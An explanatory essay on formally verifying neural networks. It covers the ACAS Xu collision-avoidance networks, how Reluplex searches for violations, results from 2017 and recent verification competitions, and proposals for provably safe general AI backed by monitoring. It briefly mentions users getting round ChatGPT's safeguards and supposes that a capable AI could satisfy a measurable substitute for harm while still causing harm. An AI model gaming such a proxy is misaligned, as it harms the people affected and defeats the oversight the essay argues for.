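A proof can rule out errors that tests and debates miss, because it covers every input in a stated range. Researchers can already produce such proofs for some neural networks. The best-known are for an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

The designers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, even with no failures in those tests, the failure rate could be as high as about two per million encounters, and that limit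 would apply only to encounters like the simulated ones.

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice

The last two inputs determine which of 45 networks to use, one for each combination of five possible pieces of previous advice and nine time settings. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes the other five inputs and scores five options: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

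### A property as an input–output condition

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that some or all of the networks should have. In plain words, property 3 is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. To prove it, they had to turn it into exact conditions. The inputs are all those for which

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
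- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on, and
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For every such input, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. The conditions allow infinitely many inputs, so nobody could test them all.

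### How Reluplex searches for a violation

The program Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, *b*. It outputs *b* if *b* is positive, in which case the unit is called active, and 0 otherwise. Once we assume which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether any input satisfies them and breaks the property.

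A network with two hidden units, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, is small enough to check by hand. One unit receives the input *x* and the other receives −*x*. The network adds their outputs:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that *y* is always below 1.5. Each unit can output as much as 1, so looking at the units separately shows only that *y* is at most 2. We therefore look for a violation, *y* ≥ 1.5, in each of the four cases.

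| Unit that receives *x* | Unit that receives −*x* | Possible inputs | Output | Can *y* reach 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | *x* = 0 only | 0 | No |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | *x*, at most 1 | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −*x*, at most 1 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | *x* = 0 only | 0 | No |

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for every *x* in the range. If we had tried to prove that *y* is always below 0.5, the second row would have given a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.5.

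With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Reluplex usually needs far fewer cases because it tries to repair a trial solution before it splits a unit into its two cases. To look for *y* = 0.5 in the example, it starts with every value at 0 and raises *y* to 0.5. It then raises the output of the unit that receives *x*, that unit's input, and finally *x* itself. The other unit now receives −0.5, so it is inactive. All the values are now consistent, and Reluplex has found the counterexample without splitting a unit.

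It also works out limits on each unit's input. If *x* were between 0.2 and 1, one unit would always be active and the other always inactive, so neither would need splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

### What the checks found in 2017

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (1) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
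| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score (2) | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" (3) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Slower intruder ahead and flying away: never "clear of conflict" (4) | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Four properties that each require particular advice in one region (5, 6, 9, 10) | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
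| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn (7) | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left (8) | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned property 2, and the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The property therefore needed correcting. The other violation, of property 8, was a real fault in which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

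### How far verifiers have come

Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools in 2026 settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, mostly within a few seconds each. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for property 1, although better hardware explains part of the difference.

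Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the claim is narrow. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 claims about small changes to the pixels of particular images for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. On two tiny image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims within the time limit. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave wrong answers on other tasks. This set also contains almost no false claims that would expose a faulty verifier.

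Proofs about individual images also don't remove the need for a holdout set. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that no small change to the pixels would make the network's correct answer wrong. Each proof covers only one image and small changes to it, so to estimate how often the same will be true of new images, a developer still has to treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample, with the usual margin of 1.4 percentage points.

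Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### From correct advice to a safe flight

Property 3 concerns head-on encounters, but it covers very little of what avoiding a collision would take. It applies only when the two aircraft are less than a second apart, approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. A strong turn in that time would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet, so if the two are at the same height, it is already too late for a turn to help much. A network could satisfy the property and still have given bad advice ten seconds earlier.

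To prove that aircraft won't collide, researchers also have to model how the aircraft move, because each turn changes the situation the network advises on next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gave such a proof for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had one for the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

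Two years later, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, concluded that the networks were not safe. They divided the possible positions of the aircraft into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find how the aircraft could have reached them. Their assumptions favoured the networks: perfect sensors, aircraft that followed advice instantly and turned ideally, and an intruder that flew straight. The 2017 proofs were still valid, but they did not cover the sequence of decisions that leads to a collision.

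A proof that did cover it would also depend on its assumptions about the intruder. If the proof assumes the intruder flies straight, it doesn't apply to one that turns. An intruder may turn because its pilot has seen the other aircraft, or because it also carries a collision-avoidance system.

A smaller problem is that verifiers generally treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas an aircraft computer rounds its results. If two options have almost equal scores, rounding can change which score is lower. Reluplex also rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues limited the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. Developers can reduce the risk by proving that the difference between the scores is too large for rounding to reverse their order.

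Retraining creates another gap, because each proof applies to one fixed set of weights. Retraining a network to fix property 8 could break a property that the old version satisfied, so the developer has to prove everything again. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which developers return to the data or the training when a model fails a test or a formal check, and then verify the new model. For ACAS Xu, 186 checks at three seconds each now take less than ten minutes, so a developer could retrain every night and release only networks that pass.

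A system that keeps learning during use would need continual recertification. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework for this, designed at a US Navy research centre. One component would generate likely future data and check whether the system could handle them. In trials with images of rotated digits, retraining helped when the rotation changed slowly but not when it changed quickly. The researchers left experiments on certification for later.

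### Guarantees for general AI

The ACAS Xu properties concern a network's outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose guarantees about the effects of outputs, including for far more general AI systems. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

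Their approach has three parts.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it fails.

For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how both aircraft fly, and the specification would be that they never come too close. Both are much harder to write for a chatbot, because whether its advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If developers use a measurable substitute for harm, a capable AI may satisfy it and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of what the AI should do, and that AI could help people write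 and criticise specifications. They also suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the further objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but 37% over a million. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and past data can justify it only if the future resembles the past.

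They next reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But the AI might hold that knowledge in a form that people cannot read or check. It would also need only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose.

They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing down a wrong assumption doesn't make it less harmful, and a developer who trusts the proof may watch less closely for errors.

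*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that accurate predictions from a learned world model do not ensure safe decisions. A planner that picks the action with the best predicted outcome tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Developers make a similar mistake when they keep the highest of many test scores.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest dealing with people, who are especially hard to predict, by listing a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. For example, an aircraft model could allow the intruder to turn either way at up to 3 degrees per second. A wider range makes the guarantee more useful but harder to prove. If the range is too wide, the guarantee is false, because no advice can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one whose pilot is determined to hit it.

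### What cheaper proofs can and cannot fix

In 2024, proving even simple facts about software took experts a great deal of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. They outlined a system in which one model translates the mathematical literature into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and a program checks every proof. Both models then learn from the proofs that pass. A checking program of a few hundred lines can be enough, so nobody has to read a long proof to trust it.

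AI has already made network verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to write one called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and gave no incorrect answers.

Making proofs easier to produce should help with several of the gaps in the ACAS Xu work. AI could prove properties of the code that runs on the aircraft, including how it rounds numbers. It could also produce new proofs after each retraining, in a form that a separate program can check, so a bug in the verifier would matter less. Large networks may still be hard to verify, because some true properties may have only extremely long proofs.

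Unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, which concerns exactly defined objects, a theorem about aircraft collisions needs premises about sensors, wind and other pilots. A checking program can confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not that they are true. For example, an AI could write a flawless proof that two aircraft will never collide if the intruder flies straight, but the proof would not rule out a collision if the intruder turned.

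The premises are hardest to justify when the surroundings respond to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Releasing the cars would then make a model based on earlier traffic wrong. To prove anything about the later traffic, developers need to estimate from observation a limit on how much drivers will change. Björkegren and colleagues needed months of experiments in Nairobi to estimate how easily people could change a few phone habits.

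For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore combine proof with monitoring. Software in the car would check whether the assumptions of the world model still held and, if not, hand control to a simpler backup system. The backup would have a more limited guarantee that rested on weaker assumptions. A car's backup can often pull over and stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple fallback.
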